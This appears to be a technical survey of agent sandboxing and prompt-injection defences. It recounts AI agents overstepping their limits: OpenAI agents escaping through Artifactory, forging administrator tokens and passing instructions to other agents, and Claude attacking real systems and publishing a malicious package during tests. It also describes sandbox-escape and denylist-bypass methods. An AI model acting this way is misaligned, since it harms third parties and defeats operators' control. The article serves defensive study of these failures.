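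OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and isolates their network traffic both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It also bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet through other services, except one that provides cached pages.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but people had already seen warnings in May and June and had not stopped the agents. A change in how staff respond to alerts may matter more. Those who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

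### Credentials that expire

Developers often give an agent an ordinary access token in an environment variable or a file. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls this arguably the simplest method but the least secure, since the operator has to trust that nothing in the sandbox will leak the token.

A leaked credential is less useful to an attacker if it expires soon. The operator gives each job an identity token that only proves which job it is. The job exchanges this for a short-lived access token, and the operator can cancel the identity when the job ends. The access token should also permit only what the job needs, such as reading one repository. Cloudflare notes that many services do not accept identity tokens.

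The 14 Hugging Face credentials in the public dataset still worked when the agent found them, which would have been much less likely if they had expired within an hour. OpenAI's own systems had a similar weakness. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous Artifactory tokens that were valid for a year.

Token expiry does not help if an attacker can issue new tokens. On 19 July, agents running another internal OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's cache, and used it to create a new administrator token. The signing key should stay in a separate process that issues tokens on request, as in OpenSSH.

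### A broker that attaches the secret

A credential broker keeps the secret out of the sandbox altogether. Willison describes how Deno Sandbox, a hosted service for running code, does this:

1. The operator gives the service a key and names the site that may receive it.
2. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that would normally hold the key contains a meaningless placeholder.
3. The agent's program puts the placeholder in its request, as if it were the key.
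4. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the key if the request is going to the named site.

If a prompt injection makes the agent send its environment variables to an attacker, the attacker receives only the placeholder. Cloudflare's version needs no placeholder, because the program sends GitHub a request without credentials and the proxy adds them.

The agent can still use a token it cannot see. If the broker attaches a powerful GitHub token to every request, the agent can delete a repository as easily as read it. The potential damage is growing because companies are giving agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* states that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, a level the company would have refused to grant a year earlier. The broker should therefore check the requested operation as well as the site.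 For the test-fixing agent, it could allow only downloads and a proposed change to one repository.

When a broker adds a secret to a request, some services may repeat that part of the request in their reply, which could return the secret to the sandbox. OpenAI lists this among the ways its agents captured credentials. The broker can prevent it by attaching the secret only to requests for approved functions of the service and removing it from any reply. Because a broker may hold secrets for many jobs, it should run separately from the package proxy and other services that the agent can attack.

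### What a rate limit can protect

A rate limit caps how much data can leave a system each second. Suppose a model's weights occupy one terabyte (10<sup>12</sup> bytes) and the operator caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte (10<sup>6</sup> bytes) per second. Sending all the weights takes 10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 11.6 days. At the same rate, sending a 40-byte access key takes less than a millisecond. The table also includes two private files that OpenAI's agents took in July.

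| Data | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | 40 bytes | 0.00004 seconds |
| Archive from a private benchmark | 16 MB | 16 seconds |
| File from a user's account | 731 MB | about 12 minutes |
| Model weights | 1 TB | about 11.6 days |

Rate limits can protect model weights because the weights are so large, but they can't protect a key. Even at one byte per second, an attacker would have the key in 40 seconds, though the weights would take more than 30,000 years. Secrets therefore need a broker, a short lifetime or both.

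The cap has to apply to all routes out of the system combined. If each of 1,200 sandboxes could send one megabyte per second, and each sent a different part of the weights, the full terabyte would leave in about 14 minutes. A thief might also accept a less precise copy. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the time to send the weights from a single sandbox at that rate from 11.6 days to 2.9.

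A machine that only serves text can have a much lower cap. At roughly four bytes per token, 10,000 tokens per second is about 40 kilobytes per second. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second would leave some room for the rest of each message and make the theft take almost four months.

The extra time helps only if somebody notices the traffic. OpenAI's new network controls include alerts for unusual volumes of data, but its report gives no thresholds. These alerts should cover internal services too, because agents sent Artifactory enough traffic to crash it before OpenAI took it offline.

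### Tests that already had internet access

In other incidents, the models did not have to escape because the test environment was already connected to the internet. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs. In an explanation quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had told Claude in the prompt that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the connection on.

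Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and broke into them using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Claude targeted one company because it had the same name as a fictional company in the test. In another run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to the public Python registry. The package ran on 15 real systems before automated scanning led to its removal about an hour later.

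The network block was missing. A connection test before each run would have revealed the mistake. The false statement in the prompt made matters worse because it gave Claude a reason to think that anything it could reach was a legitimate target.

Meta and Google also traced incidents to test environments wrongly connected to the internet. Green describes Google's incident as a fairly mild attack by Gemini on some websites.

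The UK's AISI had deliberately turned on internet access for its runs in late July, so no network block failed. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). According to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), agents invented online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. The runs lacked limits on what agents could do on sites they were allowed to visit. A proxy could let agents read pages freely but require a person's approval before they open an account or send a message.

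James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Gazette that OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations are plausible but hard to verify fully, because the public knows few details of what happened. He also acknowledged that a company has reasons not to publish a detailed description of its sandbox.

### Would a better sandbox be enough?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that isolating each agent is enough. He first cites OpenAI's message board, where instructions that one agent left in the package cache changed what other agents did, even though the agents ran in separate sandboxes. OpenAI's alignment researchers have also found that models will pass on a self-copying prompt injection, although Green says nobody has seen this outside tests.

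According to Green, these findings supply the two parts of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. One is text that takes control of an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text to the next one. He asks readers to imagine email, Slack or WhatsApp in place of the package cache, and people's personal assistants in place of the test runs. The worm could spread through messages the assistants were allowed to send, even if every assistant stayed inside its sandbox.

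Others had already argued that the July incident showed only that OpenAI's sandbox was weak. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, wrote on 22 July that even an open-weight model from 2025 could similarly escape from most networks if it had a suitable harness. He thinks the incident surprises only people who assumed that OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. The chief executive of Coder likewise argues in TechRadar that poorly built sandboxes are easy to escape, and says they are worse than the access controls and separated privileges common on company networks.

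The events of July partly support this reply. The network controls outside the virtual machine held even when an agent had superuser rights inside it. If each sandbox had used its own read-only packages, the agents would have had no board and no way out through Artifactory.

A sandbox has to hold even when its software has flaws. The agents found several unknown flaws in Artifactory, including new ones after OpenAI had rebuilt it. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who watched GPT-5.6-Cyber break out of an ordinary virtual machine and concluded that such machines offer too much to attack. To have held in July, the sandbox would have needed fewer services within the agents' reach and a second barrier behind each one.

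An operator can block a test-fixing agent from exchanging messages with strangers, because its work doesn't require it. This does not resolve Green's worry about personal assistants. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so blocking those channels would make it useless.

An operator can still slow a worm down. If each infected assistant sends the worm's text to *n* others, and each of those follows it with probability *q*, the worm keeps growing only when *nq* is greater than 1. If one assistant in twenty follows the text, each infected assistant has to reach more than twenty others for the worm to keep growing. Requiring approval before an assistant writes to many people, or to anyone new, lowers *n*. Training models to resist prompt injection lowers *q*, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until more assistants follow it.

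## What can go wrong between the sandbox and the programs around it?

A coding agent on a developer's machine shares the project folder with an editor, a version-control program and other tools that run outside its sandbox. If one of them acts on a file that the agent wrote, the agent's output can affect the whole machine even if the kernel has no flaw. The harness can also cause this problem by running a command outside the sandbox because its text looked harmless.

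### What each agent puts in the sandbox

Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can all confine shell commands, but they treat other programs differently. The most important of these are hooks and MCP servers. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as after each edit. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

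The table draws mainly on Anthropic's sandbox documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, as they stood on the dates shown. The last three entries for Gemini CLI describe its standard profile on macOS.

| | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | Gemini CLI (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | No |
| Shell commands | Inside | Inside | Inside |
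| Built-in file tools | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Hooks | Outside | Unclear | Unclear |
| MCP servers | Outside, if local | Outside | Unclear |
| Files that commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project folder |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly all | Most | Most |
| Network | Each new domain needs approval | Off | Open |

Bolin described Codex's sandbox as covering only the shell tool, but OpenAI's June guide also includes Codex's built-in file operations. Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to individual accounts on 18 June, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, and is moving those users to a newer product, Antigravity. People with paid API keys can still use Gemini CLI.

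In Claude Code, the harness checks permission rules before a file tool runs, while the sandbox restricts commands. The University of Vermont warns that blocking access to a file through one of these routes does not automatically block it through the other. For example, a sandbox setting that stops commands from reading a private key does not stop the built-in Read tool from opening it. A permission rule that denies Read covers both, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's configuration.

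In Claude Code, hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access, so a bad server can do as much damage as a bad command run without a sandbox. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 7.2 per cent had ordinary vulnerabilities and 5.5 per cent had harmful instructions in their tool descriptions.

The sandbox can also be missing when a developer thinks it is on. If Claude Code cannot start its sandbox, perhaps because bubblewrap is not installed, it runs commands unsandboxed unless the operator has set `failIfUnavailable`. Codex instead falls back on a bundled helper and displays a warning.

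When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may offer to run it again without a sandbox. In manual mode the developer has to approve this, in auto mode a separate model decides, and in the mode that bypasses permissions no approval is needed. Gemini CLI instead asks for only the folder or network access that the command needs, and the permission lasts for one run.

### When the check and the shell disagree

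A harness often decides whether a command needs approval by comparing its text with a list. The shell then fills in variables, joins commands and can use the output of one command as part of another. Security engineers call it a parser differential when the checker and the shell interpret the same text differently. The program that the shell starts also has its own options and configuration files, and a related fault occurs when the checker recognises the program's name but not what its options do.

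Codex had the second kind of fault. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that Codex treated a Git command as safe because its name sounded read-only, although some ways of running it had side effects. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. In Codex's cautious `untrusted` mode, Git commands that redirect output or override configuration now need approval.

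Denylists, which name forbidden commands, do badly in tests. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a program that uses a language model to look for ways around such lists and tries them in a sandbox. Of 1,709 denylists collected from GitHub, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Some of those lists may never have guarded anything important, but a shell allows too many ways of writing a command for any denylist to anticipate them all.

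The fix is to let the operating system limit the running process, because the kernel acts on the requests a program makes rather than the text that started it. If a harness has to match text, it should split the command into a program and its arguments, start the program without a shell, and ask a person about anything it cannot interpret.

Claude Code follows part of this advice. Developers can list commands that run outside the sandbox, such as those for Docker, but a line with several commands runs outside only if every command matches the list. If any part of the line redirects to a file, the whole line stays inside. With these rules, a matching error usually makes a command fail.

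In other settings, a developer's rule allowing a command also approves running it again outside the sandbox without a prompt, which leaves the text check as the only barrier.

Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, gave independent evidence that such boundaries fail in ordinary use. According to Rashidi, contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent. The rules excluded modes without permission checks and attacks that only persuaded the model to say something. The contest paid $40,000 for one flaw in how Codex neutralised its input. Several other attempts used flaws that the makers already knew about.

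### When something changes between the check and the use

In a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed. Suppose a developer reads a test script and allows the agent to run it by name from then on. The approval covers the name, so it still applies after the agent edits the script. Anthropic advises developers to review such a script whenever the approval prompt appears.

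Codex's network filter has the same fault. Before allowing a hostname, Codex looks up its address and blocks the hostname if the address is on a private network. The domain's owner could return a different address when the program looks up the name again to connect. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but does not remove it, and that a complete fix would make the connection use the address Codex checked.

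That fix, checking the copy that will be used, applies generally. A harness can store a hash of an approved script and ask for approval again if the hash changes, or run a copy that the agent cannot write to. Permissions should also end with the job that needed them. In Claude Code's auto mode, an approved list of extra hosts applies to one command and only while it runs. PORTICO, a research system in Rashidi's survey, withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

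Weaker remedies leave most of the problem unsolved. In *Mind the Gap*, the first study of these faults in language-model agents, researchers rewrote prompts, monitored for changes and merged some checking and acting tools into one. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with faults from 12 to 8 per cent on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

Rashidi also places a Claude Code flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in this class. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the developer had said whether to trust the project. Strictly, the code ran before the check, so nothing had to change in between. The remedy is to load nothing from a project until the developer answers. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes this rule for Codex, which ignores a project's settings, hooks and rules until the user trusts the project.

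### When a trusted program acts on the agent's file

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its rights on behalf of someone who has fewer. Editors easily become confused deputies because a project folder can contain both source code and settings that determine which programs the editor starts.

Cohen and colleagues, who work for the company Pillar Security, published seven findings in July 2026. Four are of this kind:

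- Cursor's Python extension, while looking for installed versions of Python, ran an interpreter that the agent could modify.
- Cursor's Git extension acted on Git settings that the agent had written under a name the sandbox did not protect.
- Cursor ran hooks from a configuration file in the project folder.
- Antigravity ran a task from an editor configuration file that the agent had written.

In each case, the agent wrote only where the sandbox allowed. The other three findings were the Codex allowlist, a macOS profile for Antigravity that allowed anything not on a list, and a Docker daemon that Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* summarises the series as the agent writing a file that a trusted program later runs, but this describes about half of the findings.

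Cursor's developers fixed all three of its file-related flaws. Cohen and colleagues list the Docker problem as fixed too, but they give one advisory for three products, so users of each should check their own version. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, because an attacker would have to trick the user or plant instructions in a repository the user trusts. That is a weak reason to downgrade flaws in a coding agent, since developers routinely open other people's repositories. Pillar sells a product that watches for this kind of handover, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the fixes and advisories support its findings.

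One fix is to make the dangerous files read-only, even inside a folder where the agent can write. Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings and hooks, the settings folders of two common editors, shell start-up files, and Git's hooks and configuration. No allow rule lifts this protection. Codex's list in June was shorter and covered the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders. Both lists are denylists, so a newly installed editor extension can make them incomplete.

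A second fix is to give the outside program the same limits as the agent. Anthropic offers a sandbox runtime that wraps the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers, but not an editor that runs separately.

The most thorough fix is for the agent to work on its own copy of the project. The developer reviews the changes, including changes to configuration files, before any program on the host reads them. A microVM that shares the real project folder, as SideKernel does, lacks this protection. With a separate copy, however, the developer no longer sees each edit in the editor as it happens.

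### How researchers divide the subject

Researchers mostly study these faults separately. Rashidi's July 2026 survey sorted 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 groups, assigning each paper to one group by the main mechanism it proposes or measures.

| Papers in each group | Groups |
|---|---|
| 6 | Escape and attack benchmarks; access control |
| 5 | Isolation designs |
| 4 | MCP threats and defences |
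| 2 | Fragile policy enforcement; time of check to time of use; systems-security arguments; identity and credentials; foundations of prompt injection |
| 1 | Comparison of harnesses; records of execution; network egress; analysis of generated code; unrequested actions; plugin packaging; foundations of jailbreaking; safety awareness |

Rashidi claims that the groups rarely cite each other and do not build on each other's results. For example, the papers on time-of-check to time-of-use flaws and those on MCP do not cite each other, though both describe programs that check something once and rely on it afterwards. An MCP client may approve a tool's description when it first connects and never check it again. None of the isolation or access-control papers tests its defence against ShellSieve's bypasses.

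The first example is convincing, because checking again just before use would help in both cases. The second is less convincing, because a command that gets past a denylist still runs inside any surrounding sandbox. ShellSieve's failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an isolation design without a denylist would work.

The survey is also small, and its only author chose the groups. The published data file lists each paper's group and the cause it addresses but not the citations between papers, so readers cannot use it to check the central claim. Many of the papers appeared within a few months of each other, which would explain some of the missing citations.

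### What human approval catches

A sandbox has no record of what the developer wanted, so it can't detect when a permitted action is wrong for the task, such as pushing unfinished work to a shared repository. A person can, which is why Claude Code can still ask for approval before running chosen commands inside the sandbox. Codex always asks before calling an MCP tool that is labelled as destructive, though this depends on the server's labels being honest.

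Approval is a much weaker safeguard when the prompt asking for it does not show what the action will do. A person who sees only a script's name has to open the file to learn what it does, and few prompts show that an editor will later run a file the agent is about to change.

Stopping to ask may also discourage agents from doing more than the task requires. Rashidi describes a test with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing. The products differ in other ways, so the pause may not fully explain the difference. In the same test, removing a sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0 to 17.1 per cent.

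There is little evidence on how often people approve without reading. Makers describe "approval fatigue" as a known problem, but one review that Rashidi cites found that academic papers barely cover the approval methods companies deploy.

The best-known figure is an 84 per cent reduction in permission prompts when the sandbox is on, which Claude Almanac's *Claude Code Security and Sandbox*, a third-party guide, credits to Anthropic. If a session used to produce 100 prompts, the developer would now see 16 and might read them more carefully. The other 84 actions would run without anyone reviewing them, and only the sandbox would limit them. The reduction is useful if the sandbox is sound, but it does not measure safety.

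By default, Claude Code automatically approves most commands that run in its sandbox. As a result, in manual mode it prompts the developer when the agent changes a file with the editing tool, but not when the agent makes the same change with a sandboxed shell command.

### Letting a model approve

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second model answer some of the remaining approval prompts. In Codex, the user has to turn this reviewer on, and it checks only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. It looks for data theft, credential searches, destructive actions and lasting damage to security. It refuses anything it rates as critical, and allows a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses this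 reviewer for its own staff and requires Codex to stay in a sandbox.

A reviewing model does not get tired, but it can still misjudge a command whose text hides its effect. It may also read text from the same untrusted files that misled the agent. An operator needs to know what share of harmful actions the reviewer allows and what share of harmless ones it blocks, but neither company's guide to these settings gives these figures.

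Agent-Sentry, an academic system, compares an agent's actions with past runs, applies fixed rules to sensitive values and sends only ambiguous cases to a language model. According to Rashidi, it stopped 94.3 per cent of successful prompt injections on two benchmarks and allowed 95.1 per cent of harmless runs. Because about 6 injections in 100 still got through and the figures come from its own developers, an operator could use such a reviewer to replace tedious approval prompts but not the sandbox.

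Another approach is to have people review results instead of commands. The paper on YoloFS, an experimental file system, examines 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and finds that users often had to choose between unrestricted access and constant prompts. YoloFS holds the agent's file changes in a staging area, where a person can inspect or undo them. This avoids the problem of misleading command text, but it cannot undo a message that has already been sent.

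### Checks for a reviewer

- **Confirm that the sandbox is running.** Ask the agent to write a file outside the project and to contact an unlisted site. A command that the developer types into Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test anything.
- **Make failures stop the work.** The harness should refuse to start without its sandbox, and should not run blocked commands again outside it without a person's approval.
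- **List everything outside the boundary.** This includes hooks, MCP servers, file tools and any commands that the settings exclude. Move them into one outer container or virtual machine if they do not need the host.
- **Look for broad allow rules.** Rules that cover an interpreter, or a script the agent can edit, allow almost anything.
- **Find the programs that read the agent's files.** For each editor extension and Git integration, check whether the agent can write a file that the program will execute.
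- **Check which local services the agent can reach.** Docker's daemon is the most dangerous common example.
- **Prevent local changes to company rules.** NVIDIA recommends denylists that users cannot override, and blocking writes outside the project.
- **Record the handovers.** The log should show when a program outside the sandbox runs a file that the agent wrote. Codex's own event export is off by default.

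## Can privileges be divided so that untrusted text cannot choose the commands?

A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing rights that it needs for its job. An agent that handles email must be able to send messages, so an instruction in a document can turn it into a confused deputy that sends a private report to a stranger. One defence is to split the work between two models, so that the model choosing the commands never reads untrusted text. This stops most prompt injections in tests, but untrusted text can still change the data that the commands use, and the split makes some tasks much harder.

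### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model, the planner, and a quarantined model, the reader. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools. The reader has no tools and handles emails, web pages and other text that strangers may have written. An ordinary program, the controller, connects the two models and carries out the tool calls.

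Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores its text as `$VAR1`. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The reader writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`. Finally, the planner tells the controller to display `$VAR2`. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the planner never receives it, and the reader cannot delete anything.

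The reader's output is as untrusted as its input, since an injection can make the reader repeat the injected text. Willison's one exception is that the controller may pass the planner a label from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "newsletter", after checking that the label is on the list. An attacker could make the reader choose the wrong label but couldn't put an instruction in it.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and worse to use. A malicious summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

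An injection can also exploit this pattern without altering the planner's plan. If the reader extracts an email address from a document, an injection can replace that address with the attacker's, and the planner then sends the message to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this flaw in 2025 and built CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to fix it.

### How CaMeL handles an untrusted address

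*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explain the system's parts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send the report to the address in Bob's note".

The planner first writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the note. The program might look like this:

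```
note = read_file("bob-note.txt")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", note, EmailAddress)
report = read_file("report.pdf")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. When it reads a file, it tags the contents with their source and the people allowed to read them. It then gives the note to the reader, which must return a value of the type `EmailAddress`. This prevents the reader from returning a paragraph of instructions, but it could still return the attacker's address.

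The program computed `address` from the note, so the interpreter tags it with the note as its source. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. A policy for `send_email` might require that the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. If an injection has replaced Bob's address with the attacker's, the policy blocks the email or the harness asks the user to approve it.

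The policy would also block Bob's real address if he isn't on the report's list of readers. The tags are the same in both cases because both addresses came from the note. A person who knows Bob's address can tell the two cases apart if the approval prompt shows the address.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. This means that the choice and order of tool calls must stay within a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new branch.

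How much this guarantee protects depends on the program. The program above has no branches, so the note can change only the address. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without policies and found a case where the guarantee was much weaker. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool. The file's contents could then determine which commands ran, and two attacks succeeded this way.

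CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text exposes the planner to it. And the policies work only if the tags are right. CaMeL has no formal proof of this, and Garby and colleagues found errors:

- Inserting an untrusted value into a longer string made it trusted.
- A program could reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, because CaMeL added the secret's tag only if an assignment actually ran.
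- CaMeL retried failed programs from outside the interpreter, so repeated failures could reveal a secret one bit at a time.

The first error is the most worrying in ordinary use, since programs insert values into strings all the time.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, with prompt injections in the text that the tools return. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance.

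In later tests, Garby and colleagues found a greater drawback. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, then repeated them with nine different injections. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which uses a similar division. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so the totals differ.

| System | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
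| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 432 | 31 of 48 |

Dividing the models stopped almost every attack even without policies. Adding the policies stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, though the pattern was the same for both models. In about two-thirds of the task and injection pairs, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so those pairs hardly test the policies.

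Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested agents with no such defence, using a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of runs without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL without policies. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. No attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. In other work, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested.

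### When one agent instructs another

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in that test exploited the same gap. An agent can insert text from a tool into its instructions to a second agent. The second agent's planner treats those instructions as a user's request, so the injected text is also treated as trusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a request to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner read the injection in that message and added an email to the attacker.

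The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions, which the second planner reads, and named values, which it cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded with this rule. A SPELL agent that spawns a subagent and instructs it in prose would need a similar rule.

On AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-agent work with industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the system committed to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a subagent returned data for a different machine or date range than requested, and the program used it anyway.

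### When untrusted text has to steer the plan

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and a useful agent should do so. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, while all 60 tasks in its own benchmark do. It also reports severe losses for defences that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's score on these tasks as zero.

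A planner can prepare for more situations by writing more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a screen, using a program that checks the display before each action. But each extra branch is another choice that untrusted text can influence.

The test-fixing agent has this problem because the right repair depends on the error message. A planner could still write a fixed program that runs the test, gives the code and the output to the reader, applies the patch the reader returns, and repeats this up to five times. An injection in the error message could not make this program publish a package, since the program has no such step. However, the patch is code, and the next test run executes it. The division therefore limits which of the harness's tools an injection can use, but a sandbox is still needed to limit what the patch can do.

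### PerMIT and long-term memory

An agent with long-term memory can store an injected instruction in one session and follow it in a later one. Jiang and colleagues designed PerMIT, published in October 2026, to prevent this. Its reader has no tools and is a recursive language model, so that it can search a memory too large for one prompt. The planner receives opaque references to untrusted entries instead of their text.

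Before PerMIT releases an untrusted value to its planner, a person or another model must accept it at a gate that shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The planner can then read the value and change its plan, which CaMeL's planner cannot do once its program is running.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems and checked the core of both for a single user with Lean, a program that verifies proofs:

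- Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user accepted for that tool.
- If two runs differ only in their untrusted content, and everything displayed and decided at the gate is the same, the planner behaves identically in both. The theorem holds the user's inputs and the model's randomness fixed.

The proofs assume that PerMIT labels each value's source correctly, never alters stored entries and displays values faithfully. They also treat any accepted value as trusted, even if accepting it was a mistake. An approval covers a value and a tool but not a purpose. Once a user approves Bob's address for email, the agent can reuse the address in a different message without asking again.

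Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory. When a language model controlled the gate, no attack succeeded on any of four models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in up to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of memory. But even with a gate that accepted everything, attacks succeeded in at most 10 per cent of cases, so most of the protection in this test seems not to come from the gate's decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even without a defence, so its result can't show whether PerMIT helps. Jiang and colleagues did not search for injections designed to fool the models at the gate.

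PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that later users can rely on a memory entry once enough others have accepted it. In a live test, none of 12 planted injections gained enough approvals. In the simulations, the risk rose when reviewers made the same mistakes, which is a concern because each live test used a single model family for all its reviewers.

### Checking each request outside the model

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) leaves planning to a single agent and treats it as untrusted. A gateway stores protected data and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. When the agent proposes an outside action, such as emailing an invoice, the gateway records the complete request, including the recipient and the version of the document. A policy engine approves that exact request. A separate executor checks that the request still matches its approval, and that the approval is recent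 and unused, before fetching and sending the invoice. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the executor rejects the request. Only the executor can reach the outside service, as with a credential broker.

With GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.5 to 0.6 per cent, but the task completion rate also fell, from 70.1 to 60.8 per cent. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 91.7 per cent to zero. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

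SecureClaw only partly prevents untrusted text from influencing the choice of commands. The gateway strips some suspicious markers, but the summaries can include text fields of up to 512 characters, which is long enough for an instruction. An injection could therefore lead the agent to propose a harmful action, which the policy would have to block. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a coarse policy can allow an action on the wrong person or object.

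### Who writes the policies?

All these systems need someone to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, acknowledges that users have to write and maintain these policies and may tire of approving exceptions. Progent, which automatically updates an agent's tool permissions as the agent works, became much less useful on AgentDyn because accurate permissions are hard to set for a large number of tools.

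CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as requiring the agent to close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeLoT also checks the whole program before it runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states, and a tool called a model checker examines every possible path through them for violations. If it finds one, the planner receives that path and can repair the program. CaMeLoT assumes that loops can run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

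Randori gives the planner more discretion. Before reading any untrusted text, the planner can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for a sensitive call. This helps explain why Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without policies.

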